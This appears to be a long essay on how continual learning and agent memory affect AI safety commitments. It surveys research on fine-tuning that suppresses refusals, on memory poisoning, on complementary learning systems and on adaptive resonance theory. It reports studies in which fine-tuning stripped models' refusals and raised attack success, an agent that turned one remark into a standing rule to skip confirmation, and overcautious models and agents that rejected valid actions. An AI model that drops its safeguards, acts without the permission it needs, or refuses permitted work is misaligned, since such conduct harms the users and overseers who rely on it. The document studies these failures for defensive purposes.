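Palit and colleagues trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new people whose details overlapped with only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, then partly recovered even though the model never saw those facts again, so the information must have survived the collapse. Early in the new training, the model's internal states had shifted together in a direction that favoured the new answers, which hid the old facts without scrambling them. Removing this shift eliminated the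 collapse but could not repair a slower loss of individual facts that followed.

Fine-tuning on examples in which the model always helps might similarly shift it towards compliance. This inference extends results about facts to refusals, but several findings fit it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that plain fine-tuning made Llama refuse fewer requests of both kinds. *DataShield* (2026) finds that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable in a model's internal states after harmless fine-tuning, and attributes the loss of safety to a greater tendency to comply. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), removing neurons important for reasoning made two reasoning models clearly safer, while removing random neurons did not, so their safety behaviour must have been at least partly intact beforehand.

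Guo, Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that further training suppresses safety behavior. Training on 100 harmless examples made models from two families unsafe, and training on 10 safety examples then brought attack success back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The researchers also started each answer with a fixed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. This reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another that had received more safety training.

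These repairs have other possible explanations. A model forced to begin with an apology may refuse almost anything, and 10 examples of refusal could have a similar effect. The main results include no test of whether the repaired models refused harmless requests. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the damaged model also restored 97% of its preference for refusing, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the final layer's state almost entirely determines the next word.

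How quickly safety training failed also depended on the fine-tuning method. Updating all the weights on 100 examples raised the success rate of attacks on the standard Llama model from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

Other studies find that fine-tuning changes the internal structures behind refusal. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) found a set of directions in Llama-3.1-8B's internal states that accompany refusal. Training on only 10 harmful examples shifted these directions, and harmful prompts activated them less. *RefusalGuard* concludes that the training moved the structure itself rather than only reducing its use. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) similarly reports that harmful fine-tuning rotated directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54 degrees. Both results come from harmful training data,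 so training on a company's emails may not have the same effect.

A model's main refusal direction can also move without the model losing its safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that this direction rotated about as far in Mistral during plain fine-tuning, which made the model less safe, as during training on example refusals, which made it much safer. After Llama had the same refusal training, removing the direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals, so the model was presumably refusing through some other mechanism.

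Short training on harmless data seems mostly to suppress refusals, while longer training probably also erodes them, as it did the facts in Palit and colleagues' study. If the office assistant's refusals were only suppressed, restoring them would take little effort. But they would give no protection until someone noticed and restored them, and the next batch of emails could suppress them again.

If safety training often leaves harmful abilities in place, developers can instead try to prevent a model from acquiring them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers limited such knowledge during initial training. These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on material about biological threats. This approach would not help with the assistant's commitments, because the assistant needs to know how to send a contract.

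### Agents whose weights stay fixed

Most of the agents in the earlier experiments never retrained their models, but some of the agents Shao and colleagues tested did, and they became less safe. If the weights stay fixed, a new note in memory can lead an agent to do something its model was trained to refuse, but it cannot erase that training. Replay, EWC and projection change how a model is trained, so they cannot repair a bad note.

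Yu and colleagues argue that the same kind of interference affects agents whether they change their weights, workflows, skills or memories. Their derivation assumes a smooth loss with gradients, so it applies directly to weights but only by analogy to a text file or a list of skills. Their experiments are more informative, but they tested whether agents could still do earlier tasks, not whether the agents stayed safe.

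In one experiment, a customer-service agent repeatedly rewrote its own workflow to handle complex cases. It kept adding checks, some of which rejected valid actions, and ended up solving 41.8% of simple cases. A version that had to preserve key behaviour from its original workflow solved 52.8%. It also solved more of the complex cases, 33.4% compared with 23.9%, so preserving old abilities did not prevent it from gaining new ones.

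In another, an agent kept a limited number of written skills for solving math problems and deleted the least used when it ran out of room. As it moved from algebra to geometry and number theory, new skills displaced old ones. Merging similar skills and protecting useful ones improved final scores by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Similar protection for an agent's memories reduced the average loss on old tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%. For workflows and skills, the tables only give scores from after the changes, so they show the benefit of protection more clearly than the size of the original loss.

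Deleting the least-used memories would be a poor rule for safety commitments. The office assistant might need its email ban only twice a year, and even a system that protected memories according to their past usefulness could discard it. The ban would need protection because of what it forbids, however rarely it comes up.

A fixed model may also change later if the company rents it from a developer, who can retrain it and release a new version. The assistant would keep the same notes, but whether it still asked first would depend on weights the company had never tested.

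## What do complementary learning systems suggest about fast and slow memory?

Replay preserved refusals more consistently than the other methods Alssum and colleagues tested. It is also the central mechanism in complementary learning systems theory, which describes how the brain remembers. According to the theory, an animal needs a fast store that records individual experiences and a slow store that gradually extracts what they have in common. Designers of agent memory often cite this theory. It gives good reasons for adding new knowledge to a network's weights gradually, but less guidance on how to keep a rule.

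### A fast store, a slow store and replay

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out to explain why losing the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, harms recent memories more than older ones. In 1957, Scoville and Milner described HM, a patient whose surgeons had removed much of his hippocampus. He could barely form new memories of events and had lost those from the preceding weeks and months, but his older memories seemed intact. In similar findings from experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on that experience, while rats that lost it later did much better. Fading can't explain this pattern, because it would have weakened the older memories more.

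In the theory, the hippocampus records an experience quickly by changing connections among its own neurons. It later reactivates the experience in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which holds general knowledge and skills. Each reactivation, called a replay, changes the cortical connections slightly, and eventually the cortex can recall the experience without the hippocampus. This transfer, called consolidation, can take 15 years or more in people. Replays alternate with other experiences, so the cortex learns new and old material together.

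The two stores also represent experiences differently. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) illustrates this with a network of five input units, three of which are active in any experience. Two similar experiences share two of their three active units, an overlap of 67%. A second layer has ten units, one for each possible pair of inputs. Each experience activates three of these, but the two experiences share only one, so the overlap falls to 33%. This reduction in overlap, called pattern separation, helps the hippocampus keep similar episodes apart. The cortex instead gives similar things similar representations, so what it learns about one carries over to the others.

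Slow learning helps the cortex estimate what is typical. Suppose a weight *w* tracks a quantity *x* that varies from one experience to the next. Each experience changes the weight by

Δ*w* = ε(*x* − *w*)

where ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. An experience *k* steps in the past then contributes a share ε(1 − ε)ᵏ to the current weight. If nine in ten birds can fly, and *x* is 1 for a bird that flies and 0 for one that doesn't, a learning rate of 1 makes the weight jump between 0 and 1 with each bird. A rate of 0.01 eventually keeps it mostly within a few hundredths of 0.9.

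### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues tested fast and slow learning on a small network that answered questions about plants and animals. Given "robin can", it had to activate "grow", "move" and "fly". After 500 passes through the facts, it represented the robin and canary similarly, and likewise the two trees. The network then trained on the old facts mixed with new ones, which covered only what kind of thing a sparrow is. Afterwards, it could also answer questions about what a sparrow can do, although it had never trained on those answers. Its representation of a sparrow resembled those of the robin and canary.

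The researchers then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. Focused training repeated the penguin facts alone, while interleaved training added them to the full set, with the same learning rate. The network learned the penguin facts much faster with focused training, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as things that swim and cannot fly. Its answers about other birds worsened most, while those about fish improved slightly, because a penguin can do everything a fish can. Interleaved training caused very little interference.

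Giving the penguin a separate representation would also have limited the damage, but a network that kept every concept apart could not have inferred what a sparrow can do. McClelland and colleagues conclude that the brain needs a separate fast store to hold new experiences while the cortex learns from them slowly.

Partners are a little like penguins for the office assistant: they resemble colleagues in many ways, since they work on the same contracts and read the same drafts, but the assistant must not email them. Fine-tuning on partner correspondence alone might change how the model treats every outsider. The sparrow example suggests that the model might also represent partners as a kind of colleague and wrongly infer that it may email them, though no training example showed this. Both predictions extend results from a tiny network to a language model.

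### When new learning can be fast

Later experiments challenged the idea that the cortex always learns slowly. Kumaran and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Tse and colleagues trained rats to find food in an arena, where each of six flavours signalled a different location. The rats took several weeks to learn the six pairs, but then learned two new pairs in the same arena after a single exposure to each. Rats did not learn new pairs this quickly in an unfamiliar arena. The rats needed an intact hippocampus to learn the new pairs, but still remembered them after surgeons removed it two days later.

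McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, returned to the penguin network to explain this. A schema is an organised body of knowledge, such as what the rats knew about the arena. The network quickly learned about a new animal that fitted its schema, such as a bird that flies, without disturbing its existing knowledge. A bird that swims and cannot fly, the only kind of case tested in the original simulation, still required slow, interleaved training. Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory so that the speed of cortical learning depends on how well new information fits prior knowledge. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, examined this dependence in other artificial networks.

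This revision is not reassuring for safety commitments. A language model has been trained on many examples of offices emailing drafts to their business partners, so "partners receive drafts by email" fits its prior knowledge well, and the company's ban is the exception. If the theory carries over, fine-tuning would teach the permissive pattern quickly, while the ban would need many interleaved examples.

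### Choosing what to replay

Replaying everything a large model has learned would be impractical. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a new experience might reactivate related memories and that the brain might interleave the experience with them, although they leave open how the brain selects memories for replay. The penguin simulation supports this idea, because most of the damage was to answers where other animals differed from the penguin. In the previous section's two-weight network, new learning did not damage an old answer when their inputs did not overlap, which gives a reason for this pattern.

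A company using this approach would prioritise replaying examples of the assistant declining to email contracts to outsiders over examples of it refusing to help build a weapon. But it is hard to predict which old behaviour will overlap with new training, and Guo, Chen and colleagues found that screening the training data gave only partial protection. It would therefore still be worth replaying some general safety examples.

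Replay can also favour important experiences over common ones. Kumaran and colleagues describe a child who has met many friendly dogs and then one aggressive one. If the cortex learned only from frequencies, the friendly dogs would outweigh the dangerous one. They propose that the hippocampus marks surprising or significant events and replays them more often. A company could likewise replay an email ban often, even if it comes up only twice a year. They also note that replay can be excessive, and suggest that in post-traumatic stress disorder, repeated reactivation may turn one experience into a dominant memory. Replaying refusals had a loosely similar effect on Mistral-7B, which became overcautious.

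The measure of importance has to suit what the designer wants to keep. *EVAF* (Han, 2026) trains a model's weights only on text that is both surprising to the model and emotionally charged, and uses replay to protect earlier learning. Typically, only 3 to 8 of 210 turns passed both tests. A plainly worded company policy might never pass the emotional test.

### Evidence against a clean division

The hippocampus also helps link separate experiences. In one kind of experiment, people study object A with object B, then B with C, and later recognise that A and C are linked. This recognition involves the hippocampus, although in the original theory most generalisation happened in the cortex. Kumaran and colleagues explain that the hippocampus could still store the two pairs separately. Seeing A and C would activate both memories, which would together activate B and reveal the link.

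Another explanation is that different pathways within the hippocampus do different kinds of learning. NeuWrite West's *Complementary Learning Systems within the Hippocampus* describes a model in which one pathway stores separate experiences while another quickly learns regularities across them. The model uses simple inputs, so it shows that such a division could work but not that the brain uses it. Some evidence also suggests that memories of specific details depend on the hippocampus and nearby regions for as long as those memories last. Kumaran and colleagues accept that these findings, together with fast learning in the cortex, make the original distinction less sharp. An agent designer therefore can't rely on the theory to show that a fast store will hold only specific details or that a slow store will change only slowly.

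### How well does the theory fit an agent?

In the obvious analogy, an agent's notes correspond to the hippocampus, its weights to the cortex, and fine-tuning on the notes to consolidation. Most deployed agents are not fine-tuned on their notes.

Adding a note therefore can't cause the kind of damage that focused training did in the penguin network. But the notes still compete for retrieval and for the model's attention. Pattern separation in the hippocampus makes similar experiences more distinct, whereas the agent's search by meaning groups similar notes together, so the forty notes about partners can keep the email ban out of the five that the software loads.

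In the theory, the slow store also generalises by averaging over many experiences, but a language model can generalise from one experience as it writes a note. In Liang and colleagues' study, the model turned a single remark during a coding chore into a standing instruction to skip confirmation. This resembles a learning rate of 1, except that the model also extended the lesson to situations it had never encountered.

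The biggest mismatch between the theory and safety commitments is that the slow store learns what usually happens, while a commitment concerns what should happen even if people often do otherwise. If a commitment forbids emailing drafts to partners but staff do so in 95 of 100 training examples, a model that learns these examples well will learn to email them. Neither store in the theory records who is entitled to make an exception.

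### Three systems that move memories into weights

Three recent systems add the missing transfer from notes to weights. Their main results measure performance on tasks, factual questions and conversations, but not safety.

*UniMem* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model frozen and trains a small block of extra parameters for each recurring task. The model uses a task's block only if its confidence that a request belongs to that task is at least 70% and higher than its confidence that the request is new. Other requests go into a buffer, and the model answers them with the help of retrieved examples. When the buffer is full, the software groups similar requests and trains a new block for each group that passes a quality check.

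UniMem created 76 blocks across 16,000 examples from 100 new tasks and left 10 rare tasks in the buffer. With Llama-3.2-3B, it answered 47.6% of questions exactly right after 100 tasks, compared with 43.6% for a single adapter trained with replay. With Qwen3-8B, the single adapter did slightly better, with 50.4% compared with UniMem's 49.9%.

Separate blocks stop training on one task from overwriting another, but an active block, like any adapter, could still counteract the frozen model's caution. The system also creates blocks for tasks that recur, so in the office it would create one for frequent correspondence with partners long before it created one for rare refusals to email a partner.

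*Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which facts to store as text and later fine-tunes the model on facts it didn't know or had wrong. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B answered 69% of questions correctly without any stored text, up from 38%. Fine-tuning also reduced the share of incoming facts that one version of the system stored from 65% to 32%, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 90%.

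The fine-tuning also damaged old knowledge. Of 7,099 facts the model had known, it could no longer reliably answer questions about 1,752, or about a quarter. For another 7,939 facts, the model had mostly failed by declining to answer, but after fine-tuning it mostly failed by answering wrongly. That change matters for an assistant that should admit when it doesn't know whether someone is an approved partner. The penguin simulation suggests a reason for the loss, since the system trains on new and corrected facts without replaying those the model already knows. Li and colleagues leave replay to future work, so their system has the theory's two stores but not its main protection against interference.

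Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, avoid fine-tuning for each user. In their system, CLAM, a second network reads the model's internal activity during past conversations and generates an adapter for the model. It carries a fixed-size summary *Q* from one conversation to the next. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

*Q*(new) = (1 − *g*) *Q*(old) + *g* *x*

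where *x* comes from the latest conversation and *g* is a learned gate between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the slow-learning rule above, but the gate can change for each conversation and each part of the summary. The system also retrieves passages from the original conversations.

On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, Mistral-7B scored 23.8% with the adapter alone, 47.7% with retrieval alone and 55.3% with both. The adapter helped most when retrieval had missed the relevant passage. This suggests that the two stores are complementary, although the adapter alone was a poor record of what people had said.

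On questions about facts that had changed during the conversations, adding the adapter raised Mistral's score from 62% to 69% but lowered Gemma's from 62% to 52% and Qwen's from 62% to 55%. With about 30 questions, these are differences of only two or three answers. Still, a company would want stronger evidence before letting such an adapter learn permissions that a manager might later withdraw.

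### Is text memory only a memo?

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that developers should distinguish a better-informed agent from one that has learned. An agent that keeps notes may perform much better, but its weights after *t* sessions are still the original ones, θ(*t*) = θ(0), so it loses all of that improvement without the notes. They compare such an agent to a person who has to consult a diary because they haven't absorbed its lessons.

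Their formal argument concerns combinations of ideas. With *k* concepts there are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Suppose an agent has stored the right answer for *n* pairs and gets at most a fraction *a* of the others right by reasoning from its stored examples. Its overall accuracy is then at most

*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) *a*

With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs. If *a* is 0.5, the agent needs at least 152 stored answers to reach 90% accuracy. If a simple rule determines all the answers, a suitable learner that updates its weights may need far fewer examples, because the number it needs depends on the rule's complexity instead of the number of pairs.

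The argument holds only if *a* is below the target. If the agent can work out the rule from its notes, or someone writes the rule down for it, text may be enough. Xu and colleagues accept this and say their claim about performance would fail in any domain where an agent with fixed weights consistently matched one that updates its weights, given the same experience and resources. They cite one comparison that favoured storing an agent's reflections in weights, especially for new types of question, and another in which examples in the context generalised about as well as fine-tuning.

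The condition probably doesn't hold for the email ban. The ban is one sentence, and no model in Chen's tests broke a company rule while the rule was in view. The assistant's difficulty is keeping the ban in view and giving it priority, rather than working out what it implies for a new combination of cases.

Xu and colleagues also consider security. If each interaction has a probability *p* of leaving a harmful record in memory, the chance of at least one such record after *N* independent interactions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at one in a thousand, that chance reaches 63% after 1,000 interactions. Checking and deleting records lowers the risk. Training the model on the records could move the harm into the weights, where it might affect more users and be harder to find and undo.

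Xu and colleagues therefore propose keeping text as the agent's everyday memory and adding a separate, controlled route into the weights. The developer would record the origin of every experience used for training and save earlier versions of the weights. Regression checks would block any update that made the model less useful, less resistant to attack or worse at retaining old learning. Information that is temporary, soon outdated or specific to one user would stay in the text store. Only lasting lessons would go into the weights, through adapters of limited scope that the developer could switch off. They present these controls as requirements, not guarantees, and did not test them on a leading model.

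The case for readable text is strong even on their account, because being able to inspect and delete a note matters most when the information is private, disputed or likely to change, as many company policies are.

### Which store should hold a commitment?

The email ban belongs in protected text, outside the notes that the assistant writes and summarises. A manager can then see who set it and change it the day the policy changes. If the company trained the ban into the weights and later lifted it, the model might keep refusing, and nobody could simply delete the rule.

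The weights are a better place for general habits, such as asking before irreversible actions or checking the current policy before contacting outsiders. These habits would remain useful after a change of policy, and compaction couldn't remove them. A trained habit could then lead the assistant to look for a rule, and the text could supply the current one. This division is my inference from the separate findings, and none of the three systems tested it. The division would not be enough alone, because an overbroad note can override a trained habit and further fine-tuning can weaken the habit.

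It is harder to decide whether unwritten practices, such as the staff's habit of waiting for legal review before discussing prices, belong in fast or slow memory. If the model were trained on examples, they would include occasions when someone forgot, and the model could learn those too. Asking the legal department to write the rule down would take less work and make it easier to check.

A company that trains a commitment into the weights should still keep the original text. Li and colleagues' system deletes a stored fact once the fine-tuned model can answer questions about it unaided. This is reasonable for a fact about geography but not for a rule, because an assistant may be able to recite a rule and still break it.

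## How does adaptive resonance theory learn new categories while keeping old ones?

Adaptive resonance theory (ART) protects old learning by restricting which inputs can change it, whereas replay repeats old learning alongside the new. An ART network compares each new input with its existing categories, and the input can change a category only if the two match closely enough. A number called vigilance sets how close the match must be. If no category matches, the network leaves them all unchanged and creates a new one.

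Stephen Grossberg proposed the theory in 1976 to explain how the brain recognises things, and he and Gail Carpenter later developed a series of networks from it. *Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART)*, the documentation for the software library AdaptiveResonanceLib, describes ART as both a neuroscientific theory and a family of algorithms. The two need separate evidence because experiments on brains can test the theory, whereas the algorithms' main guarantees are mathematical and would hold even if brains worked differently.

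### The theory of the brain

People can learn a new friend's face without forgetting their parents' faces. In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Grossberg (2000) attributes this to the brain checking what it perceives against what it expects. An object's features activate a category, which sends back a pattern of expected features. If the two patterns match well enough, they strengthen each other and stay active together. Grossberg calls this state resonance, and in his theory only resonance lasts long enough to change the connections that store the category.

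If the patterns do not match, a second system switches off the active category, and the brain searches for a better one. If it finds none, it recruits unused cells to learn the new object. Grossberg suggests that this second system includes the hippocampus, the fast store in complementary learning systems theory.

Vigilance sets how much disagreement the brain tolerates. The letters E and F look alike, so with low vigilance a learner might put both in one category. With high vigilance, the learner starts a new category for F because of the missing stroke. The learner can't tell from appearance alone which grouping is right, so it needs someone to point out that F is a different letter.

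In *Adaptive resonance theory*, Grossberg (2013) reports growing support for the theory from psychology and neuroscience, and predicts that all conscious states are resonant states. This is the founder's own assessment, and such a broad theory is hard to confirm or refute as a whole. He limits the theory to learning to recognise and predict things. Learning to move works differently, because a growing child should overwrite the old settings for controlling a shorter arm. An agent's memory arguably needs both kinds of learning, so that it can overwrite facts that change while keeping its commitments.

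### How fuzzy ART sorts an event

The most widely used algorithm in the family is *Fuzzy ART*, which Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991) present as an algorithm rather than a model of neurons. It takes inputs with *M* features, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the office assistant describes every event by two features: the stakes and the outside exposure (how far the action reaches people outside the company). The assistant has one category, "act without asking", which it learned from a meeting invitation at (0.1, 0.2).

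For each new event, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. **Complement coding.** It adds to the features *a* their complements, giving *I* = (*a*, 1 − *a*). The invitation becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8). The entries of a coded input always add up to *M*, which is 2 here.
2. **Choice.** It scores each category *j*, whose stored weights are *w*ⱼ, by *T*ⱼ = |*I* ∧ *w*ⱼ| / (α + |*w*ⱼ|). The symbol ∧ takes the smaller of each pair of entries, the bars add up the entries, and α is a small positive number. The category with the highest score goes first.
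3. **Match test.** It checks whether |*I* ∧ *w*| / |*I*| ≥ ρ, where ρ is the vigilance.
4. **Reset and search.** If the category fails, the algorithm rules it out for this event and tests the one with the next highest score.
5. **Update.** If the category passes, its weights become β(*I* ∧ *w*) + (1 − β)*w*. The learning rate β is at most 1, and setting it to 1 gives fast learning, in which the new weights are simply *I* ∧ *w*.
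6. **New category.** If every category fails, the algorithm stores the coded event as the weights of a new one.

"Act without asking" therefore has the weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8), a coded copy of its only example. The next event, an invitation to a slightly more important meeting, is at (0.2, 0.2) and has the code (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8). Taking the smaller entry of each pair gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), which adds up to 1.9, so the match is 1.9/2, or 0.95. Because this is above the vigilance of 0.9, the category absorbs the event, and with fast learning its weights become (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8).

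These weights describe a box. The first half of the weights gives its lower corner, (0.1, 0.2), and subtracting each number in the second half from 1 gives its upper corner, (0.2, 0.2). The category now covers stakes from 0.1 to 0.2 at an exposure of 0.2. In general, a fast-learning category is the smallest box that contains every event it has absorbed.

A signed contract for a partner then arrives at (0.9, 0.7), with the code (0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3). The smaller entries are (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3), which add up to 0.7, so the match is 0.35. With vigilance at 0.9, the contract fails the test and gets its own category, and the weights of "act without asking" don't change. With vigilance at 0.3, the old category expands to include the contract. Its box then stretches from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.7) and covers many high-stakes events that the assistant has never encountered, much as the overbroad notes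 in Liang and colleagues' experiments covered actions that no user had mentioned.

The result at low vigilance also depends on how the software handles unused categories. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) gives a general procedure that tests every existing category before creating one, as in the steps above. In the 1991 version, the choice step also includes an unused category with all its weights at 1. For the contract, that category would score about 2/4, or 0.5, while "act without asking" would score 0.7/1.9, or 0.37. The contract would therefore get a new category even with vigilance at 0.3. Higher starting weights make unused categories less likely to be chosen, so two programs with the same vigilance could categorize the same contract differently.

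Fuzzy ART only groups events, so opening a new category doesn't determine what the assistant should do with the contract. The surrounding software would have to supply a default, such as asking a person.

### Why a category cannot drift far

The match test limits how large a box can become. If a box has lower corner *u* and upper corner *v*, its weights are (*u*, 1 − *v*), and they add up to

|*w*| = Σ*u*ᵢ + Σ(1 − *v*ᵢ) = *M* − Σ(*v*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ) = *M* − *R*

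where *R* is the box's total side length. With fast learning, the weights after an update are *I* ∧ *w*. The category must have passed the match test to get that update, so these weights add up to at least ρ|*I*|, which is ρ*M*. Substituting this into the equation gives

*R* ≤ *M*(1 − ρ)

The same limit holds for slower learning, because the weights then fall by less. With two features and vigilance at 0.9, the box's side lengths can never add up to more than 0.2. The box always contains its first example, which has stakes of 0.1, so "act without asking" can never cover an event with stakes above 0.3, no matter how many events it absorbs or how gradually they change.

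A gate that compares each event with a moving average lacks this protection. Suppose it accepts an event if the stakes are within 0.2 of the category's average, then moves the average halfway towards the event. Starting from an average of 0.1, it accepts an event at 0.3, and the average rises to 0.2. It then accepts an event at 0.4, another at 0.5, and so on. After eight events the average is 0.9, although every event passed the test. Fuzzy ART would have accepted the event at 0.3, which widens the category to its limit of 0.2, and rejected the one at 0.4.

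The moving average gradually loses its starting point, whereas the box keeps the most extreme values it has absorbed. Nothing in the averaging rule prevents drift, although the average won't necessarily drift, since events might vary evenly around a fixed centre. Carpenter and colleagues discuss an older method of this kind, which moves the weights part of the way towards each accepted input. Moore showed in 1989 that its categories could shift endlessly without settling.

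The limit is weaker when there are many features, because it applies to the total across features and a single feature can account for all of it. With ten features and vigilance at 0.9, the limit is 10 × 0.1, or 1. A contract that resembled an invitation in nine features, such as the sender, the recipient and the time of day, could differ from it by the full range in stakes and still match. Keeping the limit at 0.2 would require a vigilance of 0.98.

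It also applies to each category separately. In the example with gradually rising stakes, fuzzy ART would open new categories at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. If the assistant's software let each new category inherit "act without asking" from its nearest neighbour, the permission would still spread across the whole range of stakes.

### Learning from a wrong prediction

A fixed vigilance is set before anyone knows which small differences will matter. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1991), in *ARTMAP*, give the example of someone who recognises bananas mainly by their shape and has learned how they taste. A green banana has the right shape but tastes different, so colour now matters. The person should learn a category for green bananas without changing what they know about other bananas.

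ARTMAP learns such distinctions from feedback. One ART module sorts the inputs, another sorts the correct answers, and links between them map each input category to the answer it predicts. Several input categories can predict the same answer. When a prediction is wrong, a procedure called match tracking raises the input module's vigilance to just above the match score of the category responsible. That category then fails the vigilance test, and the search continues until the network finds a category with the right prediction or creates one. Vigilance returns to its baseline for the next input.

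*Fuzzy ARTMAP* extends this to graded features like those of the office assistant. Suppose the network's baseline vigilance is 0.3 and "act without asking" still covers only the two invitations. The contract matches that category at 0.35, so the network predicts that the assistant may act. If a manager corrects this to "ask first", vigilance rises to just above 0.35 and the contract gets its own category, which keeps the old one small. Raising vigilance by the minimum corrects the error while keeping categories as general as possible, since a larger increase could split events that belong together.

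Carpenter and colleagues tested ARTMAP on 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms, 48% of them poisonous. Some poisonous species look almost exactly like common edible ones. The network learned from a random sample and then classified the rest. With a baseline vigilance of 0, it always gave an answer, while at 0.7 it gave no answer when the match was too low. The table shows average percentages over ten runs.

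| Training examples | Wrong, vigilance 0 | Wrong, vigilance 0.7 | No answer, vigilance 0.7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 34.2 | 0.6 | 73.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 0.9 | 36.8 |
| 125 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

With high vigilance, the network made few mistakes even early in training, because it left unfamiliar mushrooms unclassified. An assistant that asked a person in such cases would interrupt people often at first, then gradually less. Higher vigilance also needed more memory. After 125 examples, the network had 33 to 37 categories, compared with 5 to 14 at lower vigilance.

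An office assistant's task is harder than this test because partners, contracts and company policies change, and people disagree about what the assistant should have done. The test mushrooms came from the same 23 species as the training mushrooms, and the labels were probably consistent, since the network eventually reached 100% accuracy.

Match tracking also starts only after a wrong prediction. That is harmless in training, but an assistant that learned while working might already have sent the contract. If nobody noticed the mistake, vigilance would stay at its baseline. The feedback could also be wrong, like the high rating for an unreasonable refund in Shao and colleagues' simulation. Match tracking would then refine the categories to fit the error.

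### What the stability results guarantee

Brito da Silva and colleagues define stability by two conditions: a category's weights never return to an earlier value after changing, and an endless stream of inputs produces only a finite number of categories. Fuzzy ART meets the first condition because its weights can only decrease, which means the boxes that represent its categories can only grow.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that fuzzy ART with complement coding and fast learning forms stable categories for any inputs in any order, and that no category exceeds the size limit. If α is close to zero, the categories stabilize after one pass through a finite set of inputs, and showing the same inputs again changes no weights. By contrast, the earlier two-weight network lost its old answer when it learned this fast.

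But stable weights don't guarantee stable answers. Carpenter and colleagues note that some inputs may select a different category when they appear again. This can happen when a newer box has grown over part of an older one, because the choice step favours the smaller of two boxes that both contain the input. Some events that once selected an "ask first" category could therefore select a newer "act without asking" category, even if the older category's weights hadn't changed. The assistant would still have the commitment in memory but wouldn't apply it to those events.

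Old categories can also widen up to the limit, and the proof doesn't cover whether the added region belongs in them. If vigilance is 0.3, the "act without asking" category can grow to a total side length of 1.4 out of a possible 2 and still count as stable.

Bad categories are as stable as good ones. Suppose the contract had expanded the "act without asking" category to the box from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.7) before anyone objected. When a manager later corrects the assistant on the same contract, match tracking creates an "ask first" category that covers only the point (0.9, 0.7). The next contract, at (0.85, 0.65), lies inside the old box. When α is tiny, the old box scores almost 1 in the choice step and the new category scores about 0.95, so the assistant again acts without asking. A second correction would enlarge the "ask first" category, but the old box would never shrink, so the manager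 would have to correct the assistant region by region.

A person could repair this category more directly, because each box is a readable list of ranges. Anyone looking at this one would see that it allows stakes up to 0.9, and the company could delete it and let the assistant start again.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that there is room for new categories. It doesn't cover categories that the software deletes to save space.

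### Order, noise and the number of categories

The categories a network forms depend on the order of its experiences. For example, three events might have the same exposure but stakes of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4. If they arrive in that order and vigilance is 0.9, the first two share a category and the third gets its own. If they arrive in reverse, the event at 0.25 joins the one at 0.4 instead. Whether the assistant asks before acting on the middle event could therefore depend on which task it did first.

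The choice of examples had a similar effect in the mushroom experiments. Two networks trained on different samples of 125 examples were almost equally accurate (96.4% and 96.0%), but one formed nine categories and the other formed four, and they had only one category in common. After five examples, accuracy ranged from 52% to 94%. An audit of one assistant's categories would therefore reveal little about another's, even if both had the same settings and did similar work.

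Brito da Silva and colleagues list several remedies for order dependence, such as sorting the inputs first, merging categories afterwards, or training several networks on different orders and combining their outputs by vote. They still consider the problem open. *Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters* (2019) presents a version with two vigilance levels to reduce order dependence. AdaptiveResonanceLib recommends shuffling the training data, but an assistant that learns as it works can't shuffle future events.

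Because boxes never shrink, a single event with mistaken features can permanently widen a category under fast learning. Carpenter and colleagues address this by storing a new category at once but changing it slowly afterwards, using a lower β. With β at 0.1, the invitation at (0.2, 0.2) would move the upper edge of "act without asking" only from 0.1 to 0.11, and about twenty such events would be needed to move it to 0.19. This limits the effect of isolated mistakes, but the category would still widen if staff kept making the same mistake.

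Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1995) used slow learning to make fuzzy ARTMAP estimate probabilities when the same input leads to different outcomes at different times. This is suitable for estimating, for example, how likely a partner is to reply, but not for a commitment, which doesn't depend on what usually happens.

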